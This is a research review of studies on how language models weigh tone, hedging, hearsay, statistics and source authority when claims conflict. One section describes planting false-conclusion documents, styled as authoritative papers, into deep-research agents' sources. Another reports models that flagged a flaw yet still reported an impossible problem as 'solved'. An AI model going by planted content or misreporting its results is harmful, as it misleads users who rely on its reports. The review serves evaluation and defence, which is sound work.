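EoBench, which Du and colleagues released in July 2026, does include hedging. It contains 65,778 false statements in 19 phrasings. Du and colleagues tested 16 small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. For each model, they ranked the phrasings by context-following rate, which is how often the model went along with the false statement instead of its own memory. They then averaged each phrasing's ranks over the models. Ten of the 19 phrasings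 had averages that random shuffling would be unlikely to produce.

| Compared with the average phrasing | Phrasings |
|---|---|
| More persuasive | Imperative ("Remember that ..."), formal tone, appeal to authority ("According to the World Factbook ..."), supposition ("Suppose ..."), emotional appeal, speech to a small child |
| Less persuasive | Weak certainty ("might be"), belief report ("My brother believes ..."), question ("Isn't London ...?"), counterfactual |
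| No significant difference | Strong certainty ("definitely"), hearsay ("I've heard that ..."), plain statement, background assumption, "if A, then B" statement, informal, sarcastic, poetic and social-media styles |

"Definitely" had no significant effect of its own, while "might" made a false statement less persuasive. This fits the older result, in which emphasis added nothing to a page that already made its claim plainly. "Definitely" may still have a small effect, because a rank test with 16 models will miss small differences. The test also doesn't measure the size of an effect.

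Several of these phrasings differ in meaning as well as tone. A model that reads "Suppose London is the capital of France" may reasonably answer the next question within the supposition. "Remember that" is close to an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. At the other end of the table, a question or a counterfactual doesn't assert the claim, so a model that ignores it has read it correctly. Appeals to authority name a source, which makes them a test of sources as much as of wording. The clearest effects of tone are probably those of formal language, emotional appeals and the voice adults use with small children. (Why that last one should work so well is unclear. One of its examples asks where the French king lives and then supplies the answer, London.)

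All of these tests set a single statement against the model's memory, so the results don't show which of two conflicting documents the model would follow.

### Hedging whole documents

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in full-length documents. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each. They told it not to change the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it out of ten. Three were commercial models from before mid-2026, and three had open weights.

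All six models scored the confident version of a paper above the hedged one more often than the reverse. GPT-5.5 scored the confident version higher on 20% of papers and the hedged version higher on 8%, with ties on the rest. The figures were 40% and 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 36% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21% of papers and only the hedged version for 3%.

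Most of this looks like a penalty for hedging. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The hedged versions were also much further from the originals, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested the three commercial models on versions where they changed only the hedges or only the boosters (words that stress certainty, such as "invariably"). Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding boosters to the hedged versions did not reliably raise scores.

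It is hard to tell how much of this penalty is a mistake. Saying that a method "appears" to work is a weaker claim than saying it works, and a reviewer may fairly mark a paper down for it. The rewriting may also have changed some content. An automatic check of factual consistency with the originals scored the hedged versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident versions 0.965. Removing the hedges and boosters raised the hedged versions' score only to 0.935.

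The reviewers judged the quality of one paper at a time, so no document contradicted another. If the same penalty for hedging applies when documents conflict, it will often count against careful sources, because scientific and medical writers hedge a lot even when they are right, while someone planting a false claim has no reason to hedge.

### "You learned" and "someone said"

A writer can also weaken a claim by attributing it to somebody else. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how this affects models' probability estimates. Each model estimated the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, and in separate calls estimated it again with one extra sentence that should raise or lower it. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The prompt introduced the extra sentence with either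 "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

Jhang ran this test in October 2026 on 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. In 13 of them, the phrase "someone said" significantly reduced the average movement in the right direction, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. The table shows the results for the two exceptions and the most recent commercial models.

| Model | Movement with "you learned" (points) | Reduction with "someone said" (points) | Reduction as a share |
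|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 (not significant) | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | −0.6 (not significant) | −3% |

(Jhang ran GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and gpt-oss-120b through command-line agent programs whose hidden instructions he could not control.)

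Some reduction is correct, because hearsay is weaker evidence than knowledge. Jhang makes no claim about how large the reduction should be, because his data include only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate.

A rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose that the remark matters only because it makes the extra sentence more likely to be true. If that sentence had a probability b before anyone said it and q afterwards, then

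movement with "someone said" / movement with "you learned" = (q − b)/(1 − b)

For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the ratio is 0.86, so q is 0.93 if b is 0.5. The same calculation gives a q of 0.89 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.85 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a lower b would reduce all three. With b at 0.5, these models treated an unnamed person's remark as roughly 85% to 93% likely to be true. That seems reasonable for small everyday facts but much too high for a page that somebody may have planted.

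Part of the apparent discount in the averages comes from estimates that moved the wrong way. A discount should shrink a change without reversing it, unless the speaker is wrong more often than right, and the prompt gives no reason to think so. Yet "someone said" increased the number of wrong-way estimates from 22 to 28 out of 240 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 19 to 30 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rate of wrong-way estimates also rose in all seven configurations that Jhang ran locally or through agent programs.

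This test has no conflicting documents either. The extra sentence changes a judgment about a scene, and nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

### Fluent and machine-written text

Fluency differs from confidence, since a hedged sentence can read as smoothly as an assertive one. Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns high probability to the words of a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

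Wan and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of their web passages. LLaMA-2 Chat favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) passages, but the effect was small and its strength varied between models. This is only a correlation, and predictable pages may also differ from others in subject or editing, either of which could explain the preference.

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported that models favour machine-written passages over retrieved ones. Fluency is one possible reason. Another is relevance, since a passage that a model writes in response to a question sticks closely to it, and relevance alone raised win rates in the tests on web pages. To isolate fluency, a tester would have to compare passages that match the question equally well.

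The closest to a controlled test is a second pair of rewrites by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. Both versions of each paper were grammatical, but one had the wider vocabulary and more varied sentences typical of native English writers, and the other had the narrower range typical of non-native writers. Across the six reviewing models, the native-style version received the higher score 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the other, and none of the preferences was significant. When the prompt told GPT-5.5 to give weight to style, its ratio rose to 6.8, so it could detect the difference. These results make a strong preference for polished prose unlikely in these models, but they don't show how the models would treat clumsy or broken text.

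### Persuasive rhetoric

In *The Earth is Flat because...*, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied how persuasive conversations affect models' belief in misinformation. Du and colleagues summarise the result as showing that features such as persuasive tone have a substantial influence. But a persuasive conversation usually includes reasons as well as rhetoric, so the effect of the whole conversation doesn't show which of them was responsible.

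In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues compared rhetoric with ordinary explanation. They tested 14 models that can read images. Each model saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Some prompts also included a text arguing for the answer, which was either a plain explanation, a step-by-step chain of reasoning, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques.

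On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when these came with no explanation. Deliberately persuasive arguments lowered that rate by 12.5 percentage points, no more than a plain explanation (12.7 points) or a chain of reasoning (13.8 points).

Cai and colleagues then had three language models rate how rhetorical each technique was. Across the 41 techniques, the correlation between these ratings and the drop in the rejection rate was 0.00. The highest-rated technique, threats, lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and the lowest-rated, which packs in information, lowered it by 14.4. The average ratings only ranged from about 1.8 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, so rhetoric much more extreme than this might still have an effect.

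Specific support for the answer seems to matter more. Empty text in the form of an explanation made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much more likely to reject it. The plausible explanations also made the models reject fewer correct answers, down from 23.3% to about 12%. They made the models more likely to accept any answer, but did not clearly change how well the models told right answers from wrong ones.

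In this test, the text competed with a picture. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing conflicting documents. Two advocates of differing skill argue opposite sides of a legal case before a model that acts as judge. But a skilled advocate may find better arguments as well as better words, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

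### Tone and source together

A short search in December 2026 found no study that varies tone and source reliability independently across conflicting documents. Some tests change both at once, so they can't separate the two effects. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a scale that includes "One source suggests the answer might be X" and, at the top, "According to the verified source, it is X". The hedge disappears as the source becomes more reliable, so either change could explain a stronger response. Another pair of prompts in the same study avoids this problem by quoting the same sentence and changing only the description of the speaker, from a verified expert source to the user.

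*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to a test that crosses wording with source authority. It reports results for deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. The researchers tested two open-source agents, each with three models, and Gemini Deep Research. They planted documents arguing for a false conclusion among the material available to the agents, then counted how many of the final reports adopted it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the documents in four styles and attributed them to institutions at three levels of authority.

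| Planted document | Reports adopting the false conclusion, open-source agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution, research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Low-authority institution, research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High-authority institution, social-media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| Low-authority institution, social-media post | Not tested | Not tested |

For the open-source agents, a paper from a low-authority institution was more persuasive than a post from a high-authority one. The reverse was true for Gemini Deep Research, by a wide margin. Zhu and colleagues varied one factor at a time, so their results lack the fourth combination, which is needed to calculate the interaction. If style and authority add up in log-odds, the missing figures should be about 25% for the open-source agents and 3% for Gemini. A clear departure from these figures would mean that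 the effect of style depends on the source. Zhu and colleagues generated documents for every combination, so testing this would not require new ones.

The styles in this test differ in much more than tone. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote each document separately, and a research paper is likely to contain methods and figures that a social-media post lacks. The advantage of papers may come mostly from those details rather than from confident wording.

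### Why the results differ

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" The correct answer is yes even if X is false. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points when the user claimed 100% confidence rather than a lower level, while accuracy on true claims barely changed. In many of their written reasoning steps, the models checked the claim instead of answering the question. Forbidding such checks raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think".

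In that test, extreme certainty seems to have made the models more likely to dispute a false claim, whereas "definitely" made no detectable difference on EoBench. The results are compatible because Nguyen and Salim asked what the user believes, while Du and colleagues asked what is true. A peer reviewer's task differs from both because it includes judging how well a paper makes its case, and wording is a legitimate part of that.

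The amount of other text probably matters too. In a one-sentence test, the model has little to respond to except the claim and its phrasing. The web passages that Wan and colleagues used averaged 365 words and offered many other details. Effects from single sentences may therefore shrink in a realistic prompt, although the hedged research papers show that tone can still matter in a long text if it is sustained throughout.

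Whether a study finds an effect of wording can depend on the comparison it uses. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that models preferred confident papers up to seven times as often as hedged ones. If they had compared the confident papers only with the originals, four of the six models would have shown no significant gain, much like the models of 2023. For hearsay, Jhang compared "someone said" with the same sentence presented as knowledge, and found a reduction in most models. On EoBench, "I've heard that" had no significant effect, but it was compared with an average over 19 phrasings that included sarcasm and counterfactuals.

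Models also differ greatly in how much wording sways them. On EoBench, the larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models followed false statements less often than the smaller ones, while the Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions were easy to persuade at every size. Larger models resisted more overall, but their resistance tended to depend more on the phrasing. In the picture test, adding an explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by about 20 points for the open-weight models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them.

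A model with better judgment overall can still be swayed by tone. Of the six models that reviewed the conference papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed most closely with human reviewers on the original versions, but it also had the strongest preference for confident wording.

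## Testing whether the look of rigour outweighs valid evidence

A page can also seem trustworthy because it describes its methods and reports statistics. In a 2012 study by Eriksson, which Pradhan and Goley cite, a meaningless equation made non-experts think better of research. But readers can often check statistics against the rest of the text, unlike a confident tone. Pradhan and Goley tested whether language models make this check when several sources disagree, and concluded that they don't. In their results, models gave a lot of weight to a described method, and impossible statistics added nearly as much weight as sound ones. However, two of the three "impossible" statistics aren't strictly impossible, and the models were more suspicious of the one that is.

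### Six versions of one message

In the workplace chat, a manager asks the model to estimate one of three quantities: the share of customers that a start-up keeps, the revenue per dollar spent on an advertising campaign, or the share of a county's residents who have a disease. Four sources disagree on the answer. In one of the retention chats, a senior partner and one of the start-up's customers each put retention at 45%, a bank puts it at 48%, and an analyst puts it at 75%. The table shows the six versions of the analyst's message.

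| Version | What the analyst adds to "75% retention" |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "I ran it through my churn model" |
| Sound methods | 18 months of sales records, 2,400 accounts, a correction for comparing several customer segments |
| Sound methods, sound statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Sound methods, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% and p = 0.0000001 |
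| Unsuitable jargon | "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment", 2,400 accounts |
| Unsuitable jargon, fit statistic | The same, with R² = 0.89 |

A heteroskedasticity adjustment corrects for uneven scatter in the data, and mentioning it does nothing to explain how the analyst estimated retention.

The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. All are older than the strongest models of December 2026. Each model answered 20 times under every combination of conditions.

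### Which statistics are impossible

The retention interval is impossible, and a short calculation shows why. If 75% of 2,400 accounts stay, and each account stays or leaves independently, then

standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.0088

95% interval = 75% ± 1.96 × 0.88 points = 73.3% to 76.7%

The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide when it should be about 3.5, so it is about 58 times too narrow. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an interval that narrow would require about 58² times as many accounts, or eight million. Each account changes the estimate by 0.04 points, so two customers changing their minds would move it by more than the interval's full width.

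The marketing flaw is much less clear. The analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) from an experiment in 14 regional markets. Pradhan and Goley assume a permutation test, which compares the actual result with the results under every other way of assigning the markets to two groups. With seven markets in each group, there are 3,432 possible assignments, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or 0.00029. But the analyst never mentions a permutation test, and an ordinary t-test has no such minimum. If the interval in the message (a return of 3.1 to 5.3, centred on 4.2) came from a t-test with 12 degrees of freedom, the p-value against a break-even return of 1 would be about 0.00004. That is close to the "impossible" value and far below the 0.006 in the sound version.

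In the public-health chat, the flaw is a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling at about 0.75 because both measurements are noisy, and they put the highest published value at about 0.87. But *Wastewater surveillance and an automated robot* (Ou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.99 for ten-day averages in a hospital's quarantine area (0.76 for single days), and *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* reports 0.925 for one school campus. A correlation of 0.97 across eight treatment plants would be surprising, but a reader couldn't rule it out.

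### How much weight the statistics carried

The analyst's Source Preference Index (SPI) measures how far a model adopts the analyst's figure, with 1 meaning full adoption. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, backing the claim with sound methods and statistics raised the SPI by 0.45 on average compared with a bare claim. Mentioning the manager's seniority had no measurable effect, and disclosing conflicts of interest changed the SPI by only 0.02. However, the disclosures were only hints, such as "They came in on the B" about a customer that had invested in the start-up.

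Adding jargon to a bare claim made it hardly more persuasive to the models. This doesn't show that they discounted the jargon as empty, because it replaced the description of a sound study. In the marketing chat, for example, the analyst no longer reports an experiment, which is a good reason to trust the figure less.

The main result, pooled over the three scenarios, is that adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding sound ones. The average SPI was 0.56 with sound statistics and 0.51 with impossible ones, which implies roughly 0.39 for the methods alone and 0.11 for the bare claim. Most of the analyst's influence therefore came from the description of the study, and the 74% applies only to the smaller part added by the statistics.

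The pooled figure also hides a large difference between the scenarios. To compare them, Pradhan and Goley measured how far the model's estimate moved when each source switched between a high and a low figure, then calculated the analyst's share of the total movement. If the model weighted the four sources equally, this share would be 25%. The table shows the SPI for all scenarios together and the analyst's share for the retention chat, which contains the provable flaw.

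| Model | SPI, sound statistics | SPI, impossible statistics | Retention share, methods only | Retention share, sound interval | Retention share, impossible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 35% | 65% | 51% |
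| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 33% | 44% | 40% |

In the retention chat, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval about as much weight as no statistics. That meets the standard Pradhan and Goley propose, that impossible statistics should be no more credible than none. The other three models gave it a little over half the extra weight they gave a sound interval. In marketing and public health, every model gave the analyst at least as much influence with the "impossible" figure as with the sound one. This is unsurprising because a smaller p-value or a higher correlation is better evidence unless the reader knows about the ceiling.

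### Finding a flaw and using it

Pradhan and Goley also gave each model the analyst's message alone and asked it to look for problems as a statistical reviewer. The models named the retention flaw in 95% to 100% of reviews. They named the public-health flaw in 75% to 97%, except for GPT-5.4, which named it in 20%. No model named the marketing flaw in more than 23% of reviews, and Haiku 4.5 and OLMo never did. These low rates may be a poor measure of the models' skill, because the marketing flaw depends heavily on an unstated test.

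The models seldom raised these problems in the chat. Another model checked the reasoning of five of them for doubts about the impossible statistic (GPT-5.4's reasoning is hidden). It found such doubts in 12% to 29% of the retention chats and in at most 6% of the others. When a model raised doubts in a retention chat, it still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. In marketing the rate was above 80% for all five models, while in public health it ranged from 32% for OLMo to 96% for Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5, for example, noted that an interval was "extraordinarily narrow", then called the same analyst's figure the most methodologically rigorous and adopted it.

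The rates of doubt are approximate. When one of the researchers labelled 100 of the reasoning texts by hand, he found doubts in 24 and the judging model found them in 21, but only 13 texts were in both groups.

It is also unclear why the models overlooked flaws in the chat that they could find as reviewers. The two tests differ in the number of sources and in the task, since the reviewer prompt asks for problems and the chat asks for an estimate. A model might ignore the flaw even in a single message if the prompt only asked for an estimate, which could be tested directly. Pradhan and Goley added an instruction to the chat to check the statistics, but it lowered trust in sound statistics as well as impossible ones.

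### Whether it is a mistake to trust the analyst

A described method is a good reason to trust someone. The analyst in the retention chat has studied 2,400 accounts, while the senior partner offers only "my read". A sensible person would lean towards the analyst, and Pradhan and Goley agree that giving weight to sound methods is reasonable. An analyst with a wrong interval may still have the best estimate in the chat, so neither a high SPI nor an endorsement after a doubt is an error in itself.

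But an impossible interval should also reduce trust in the analyst who reported it. Suppose that 90% of analysts are careful, and that careful analysts report an impossible interval in one of 100 reports, through a misprint, while careless ones do so in one of five. After we see an impossible interval, the probability that the analyst is careful falls from 90% to 31%. These numbers are invented, but with any reasonable numbers, an impossible interval would make the analyst less credible than no interval would. Even Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 fell short of this stricter standard, because on average they ignored the statistic but trusted its author as much as before.

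Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which a precise number pulls an estimate towards itself whether or not the model treats it as credible. To test this, Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the source they would rely on most, without giving an estimate. Across the scenarios, the models chose the analyst with the impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for the bare claim. In a separate run, they named that analyst the least trustworthy source at most 10% of the time.

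This makes pure anchoring unlikely, since the models chose the analyst even when they didn't have to produce a number. But it doesn't show that the impossible statistics were the reason, because the models already chose the analyst in 62% to 98% of cases when the analyst had sound methods and no statistics. Adding impossible statistics raised that figure by more than two percentage points only for Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3, and lowered it for Opus 4.5.

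In the retention chat, Opus 4.5 trusted the analyst less when the message included an impossible interval. It chose the analyst 94% of the time with methods alone, 98% with a sound interval and 52% with the impossible one. When asked for the least trustworthy source, it never named the analyst in the first two versions but did so 31% of the time in the third. OLMo showed almost no such discount, choosing the analyst 97% to 99% of the time in all three versions. Jargon also had the largest effect on OLMo. Across the scenarios, it chose the analyst 78% of the time when the message combined jargon with a fit statistic, compared with 9% for a bare claim.

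### Evidence from inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also examined what two of the models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1, compute as they process the chat. These models have 64 layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. To build one, they averaged the activations at the end of prompts with sound methods, did the same for prompts with jargon, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The probe classifies a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

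A probe could succeed just by recognising particular words, so the researchers built each probe on one scenario and tested it on another. They scored it by how often it ranked one kind of prompt above the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe for whether a method suits the task scored 0.83 in Qwen3 and 0.92 in OLMo, and it still worked after they removed the effect of how much technical vocabulary the message contained. The probe for valid against impossible statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. Both models therefore seem to have a general signal for whether a method is suitable, but no similar signal for whether the numbers are possible. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) reports a related result from a different technique. Some internal features linked scientific quality to descriptions of rigorous methods, and a less clear group responded to jargon.

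The evidence is weak for Pradhan and Goley's claim that the signal for impossible numbers exists when a model reads the message alone and disappears in the chat. When the models read the message alone, probes did separate valid from impossible statistics in other scenarios, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. But these averages count a probe that is always wrong as a perfect one. A probe built on the public-health message scored 0.00 on the other two, meaning that it had valid and impossible statistics exactly reversed. Without this adjustment, the averages are 0.40 and 0.46. The probes probably picked up some property of the digits, such as the number's size. Within the retention scenario, a probe could still identify the impossible interval in OLMo's activations almost perfectly (0.995) during the chat. The activations therefore still contained the information, although not in a form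 shared with the other scenarios.

Causal tracing tests whether the model uses the information that probes find in its activations. The researchers added random noise to the words describing the analyst's methods and statistics, which changed the model's estimate. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate this recovered. In Qwen3's lower layers, restoring the activations at those words recovered much of it. From about layer 50 onwards, the activations at the point where the model writes its answer mattered more. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the words had almost no effect.

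The curves for sound and impossible statistics were nearly identical. But each curve shows recovery as a fraction of that prompt's own change, so a model that gave impossible statistics half the weight could produce the same curve. A further analysis avoids this problem by measuring how strongly each part of Qwen3 pushes the answer towards the analyst's figure. The push was weaker for jargon than for sound methods, but about the same for sound and impossible statistics. In both analyses the model had to answer without reasoning first, so the results can't explain what happens during a long chain of thought. The behaviour was similar with reasoning on or off in the four models that allow both.

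### Varying authority and evidence separately

In these chats, the analyst's position stays the same while the evidence changes. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied both. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then presented a counterclaim and asked again. The counterclaim came from a Reddit user, a dietitian, a professor at Johns Hopkins University or the World Health Organization (WHO). The evidence behind it was a pilot study of 24 people, a survey, a large study that followed people for ten years, or a randomised trial with 8,200 participants. The counterclaim conflicted with the model's own earlier answer, as in a conflict with memory.

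The main score is

trust elasticity = points moved towards the counterclaim / (authority level × evidence level)

with both levels numbered from 1 to 4. This makes the score hard to interpret. A model that always moved two points, whatever the source or study, would score 2 for a Reddit user with a pilot study and 0.125 for the WHO with a trial, so it would look most persuadable when the support was weakest. Qi and Lerman also describe all four models as close to immune to counterclaims that defend clearly false ideas, such as vaccines causing autism. Llama's average there was 0.26, which is about what it would score if it moved a full point every time.

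An appendix reports how authority affected the answers without this division. On the clearly false claims, all four models moved further towards the falsehood as the source's authority rose, by one to two points when the source was the WHO. On broadly defensible claims worded in absolute terms, agreement fell as authority rose. The appendix calls this backfire, meaning that the models hardened their original view, but the main text reports no consistent backfire. The positive elasticities for these claims suggest that the models started out agreeing, so the fall in agreement would be ordinary persuasion.

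Qi and Lerman also counted how often a more authoritative source produced a larger shift when the evidence was weak. Averaged over the 12 claims, this happened in 75% of comparisons for GPT-4o and in 34% to 46% for the other models. They don't report the separate effect of evidence quality, and their materials would make it hard to interpret. For example, the trial establishes "a direct causal link" between stretching and athletic performance without stating whether stretching helps or harms. A model that gave the trial no extra weight may have done so because the trial didn't support either side.

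### Related tests and newer models

A search in December 2026 found no direct replication of the chat experiment. Some earlier studies reported similar failures in other tasks. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind medical reviews and found no scepticism towards flawed designs. *BadScientist* (2025) found that AI reviewers often flagged integrity problems in fabricated papers and still recommended accepting them.

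Newer models are much better at rejecting a flawed problem when there is only one text to judge. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems that a changed value or assumption had made impossible. In one, for example, a beam carried more than its collapse load. The prompt included no warning, but each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 problems. Haiku 4.5, the only one of the 14 models that Pradhan and Goley also tested, rejected two.

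Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed 12 of their 90 problems. In all 12 replies the model stated the flaw, and in 11 it solved a corrected version but still reported the original as "solved". The chat similarly showed doubts followed by endorsement, but these models set the impossible value aside before calculating. A program that reads only the final status would miss the flaw in both cases.

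Newer models can misjudge how much a statistic should count even when it is genuine. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*) showed GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 real results from biology experiments, one at a time, and asked for the probability of a related hypothesis after each. Both models usually adjusted their probabilities in the right direction, but by more than the eventual outcomes justified. Their probabilities were no more accurate overall than a constant guess of 50%, although they ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance.

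## Testing whether models give more weight to reliable sources

A reader who can't check a document's evidence can still consider who published it. The two largest tests of whether models do this appear to contradict each other. Schuster and colleagues found that models consistently favour some types of source, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues found that a news outlet's reliability made almost no difference. Smaller studies suggest that both results hold. A broad label such as "expert" can change a model's answer, but the name of a particular website usually has little effect, even when the model can identify the better site if asked.

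### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster and colleagues labelled conflicting tables about invented entities with invented sources and tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution (government offices and newspapers) over both kinds of individual (named people and social media users). The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second, with named people and social media users roughly tied. All 13 models favoured a table with any source over one marked "No source available".

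Among sources of the same type, all the models also tended to follow the more popular ones, such as newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Personal details had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured older people, people with academic titles and women, although the human studies that Schuster and colleagues cite found that people judged men more credible.

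Models can agree on a ranking without holding it strongly. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, labels raised the probability of the government's answer by 29.6 percentage points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other source was a social media user. From an even start, 3.4 points is a shift of 0.14 in log-odds. That would be the right adjustment if governments were right 73% of the time and social media users 70%. (Position bias lowers these averages, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger.)

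Most models also chose an answer when they had no good reason to prefer one. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10% of the probability on tables without source labels. Adding labels raised the option's probability in eight models and lowered it in only three, even though labels provide a reason to choose between the answers. The ranking of source types stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models.

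### Named news outlets

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran about 670,000 trials of Learn2Discern, in which a model can revise a numerical answer after reading a real news site's figure. They tested 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5, from 2025. Overall, how much a model changed its answer correlated at 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

| Model | Source discernment | Reliability propensity | Truth discernment | Correct defense |
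|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response to source or truth | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.032 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The reliability propensity is the matched-pair propensity described earlier. The source discernment scores probably pool all five of the study's prompts, including some designed to improve those scores. Their margins of error are about 0.01, which implies roughly 50,000 trials per model, about five times the number of sampled combinations.

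Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models improved on truth discernment but not on source discernment, though the comparisons between related models are mixed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had significantly higher source discernment than their "mini" versions, while GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 14B did no better than their smaller relatives. GPT-4o also improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-5 lost most of that gain. Even the best source discernment score, 0.06, is close to zero.

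Truth discernment rose in all four comparisons of an older model with a newer one. The negative scores are partly due to how the measure works. If a model correctly answers 62 and then adopts whatever number it reads, a claim of 124 changes its answer by 62 and a claim of 186 changes it by 124. Because the less accurate claim produces the larger change, a model that accepts every claim can get a negative score without favoring false ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept only 53% of its correct answers, so it probably scored −0.25 because it readily adopted the claims it read.

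Among the trials in which a model was wrong and changed its answer, slightly more moved away from the truth (22.1% of all trials) than towards it (21.3%). Four in five claims in this test were false, probably a much higher share than in most search results. Models also made better use of claims on the question sets where their first answers were more accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, that accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratio of good changes to bad ones. This result is more worrying for retrieval, which is supposed to help most where a model's own answers are least accurate.

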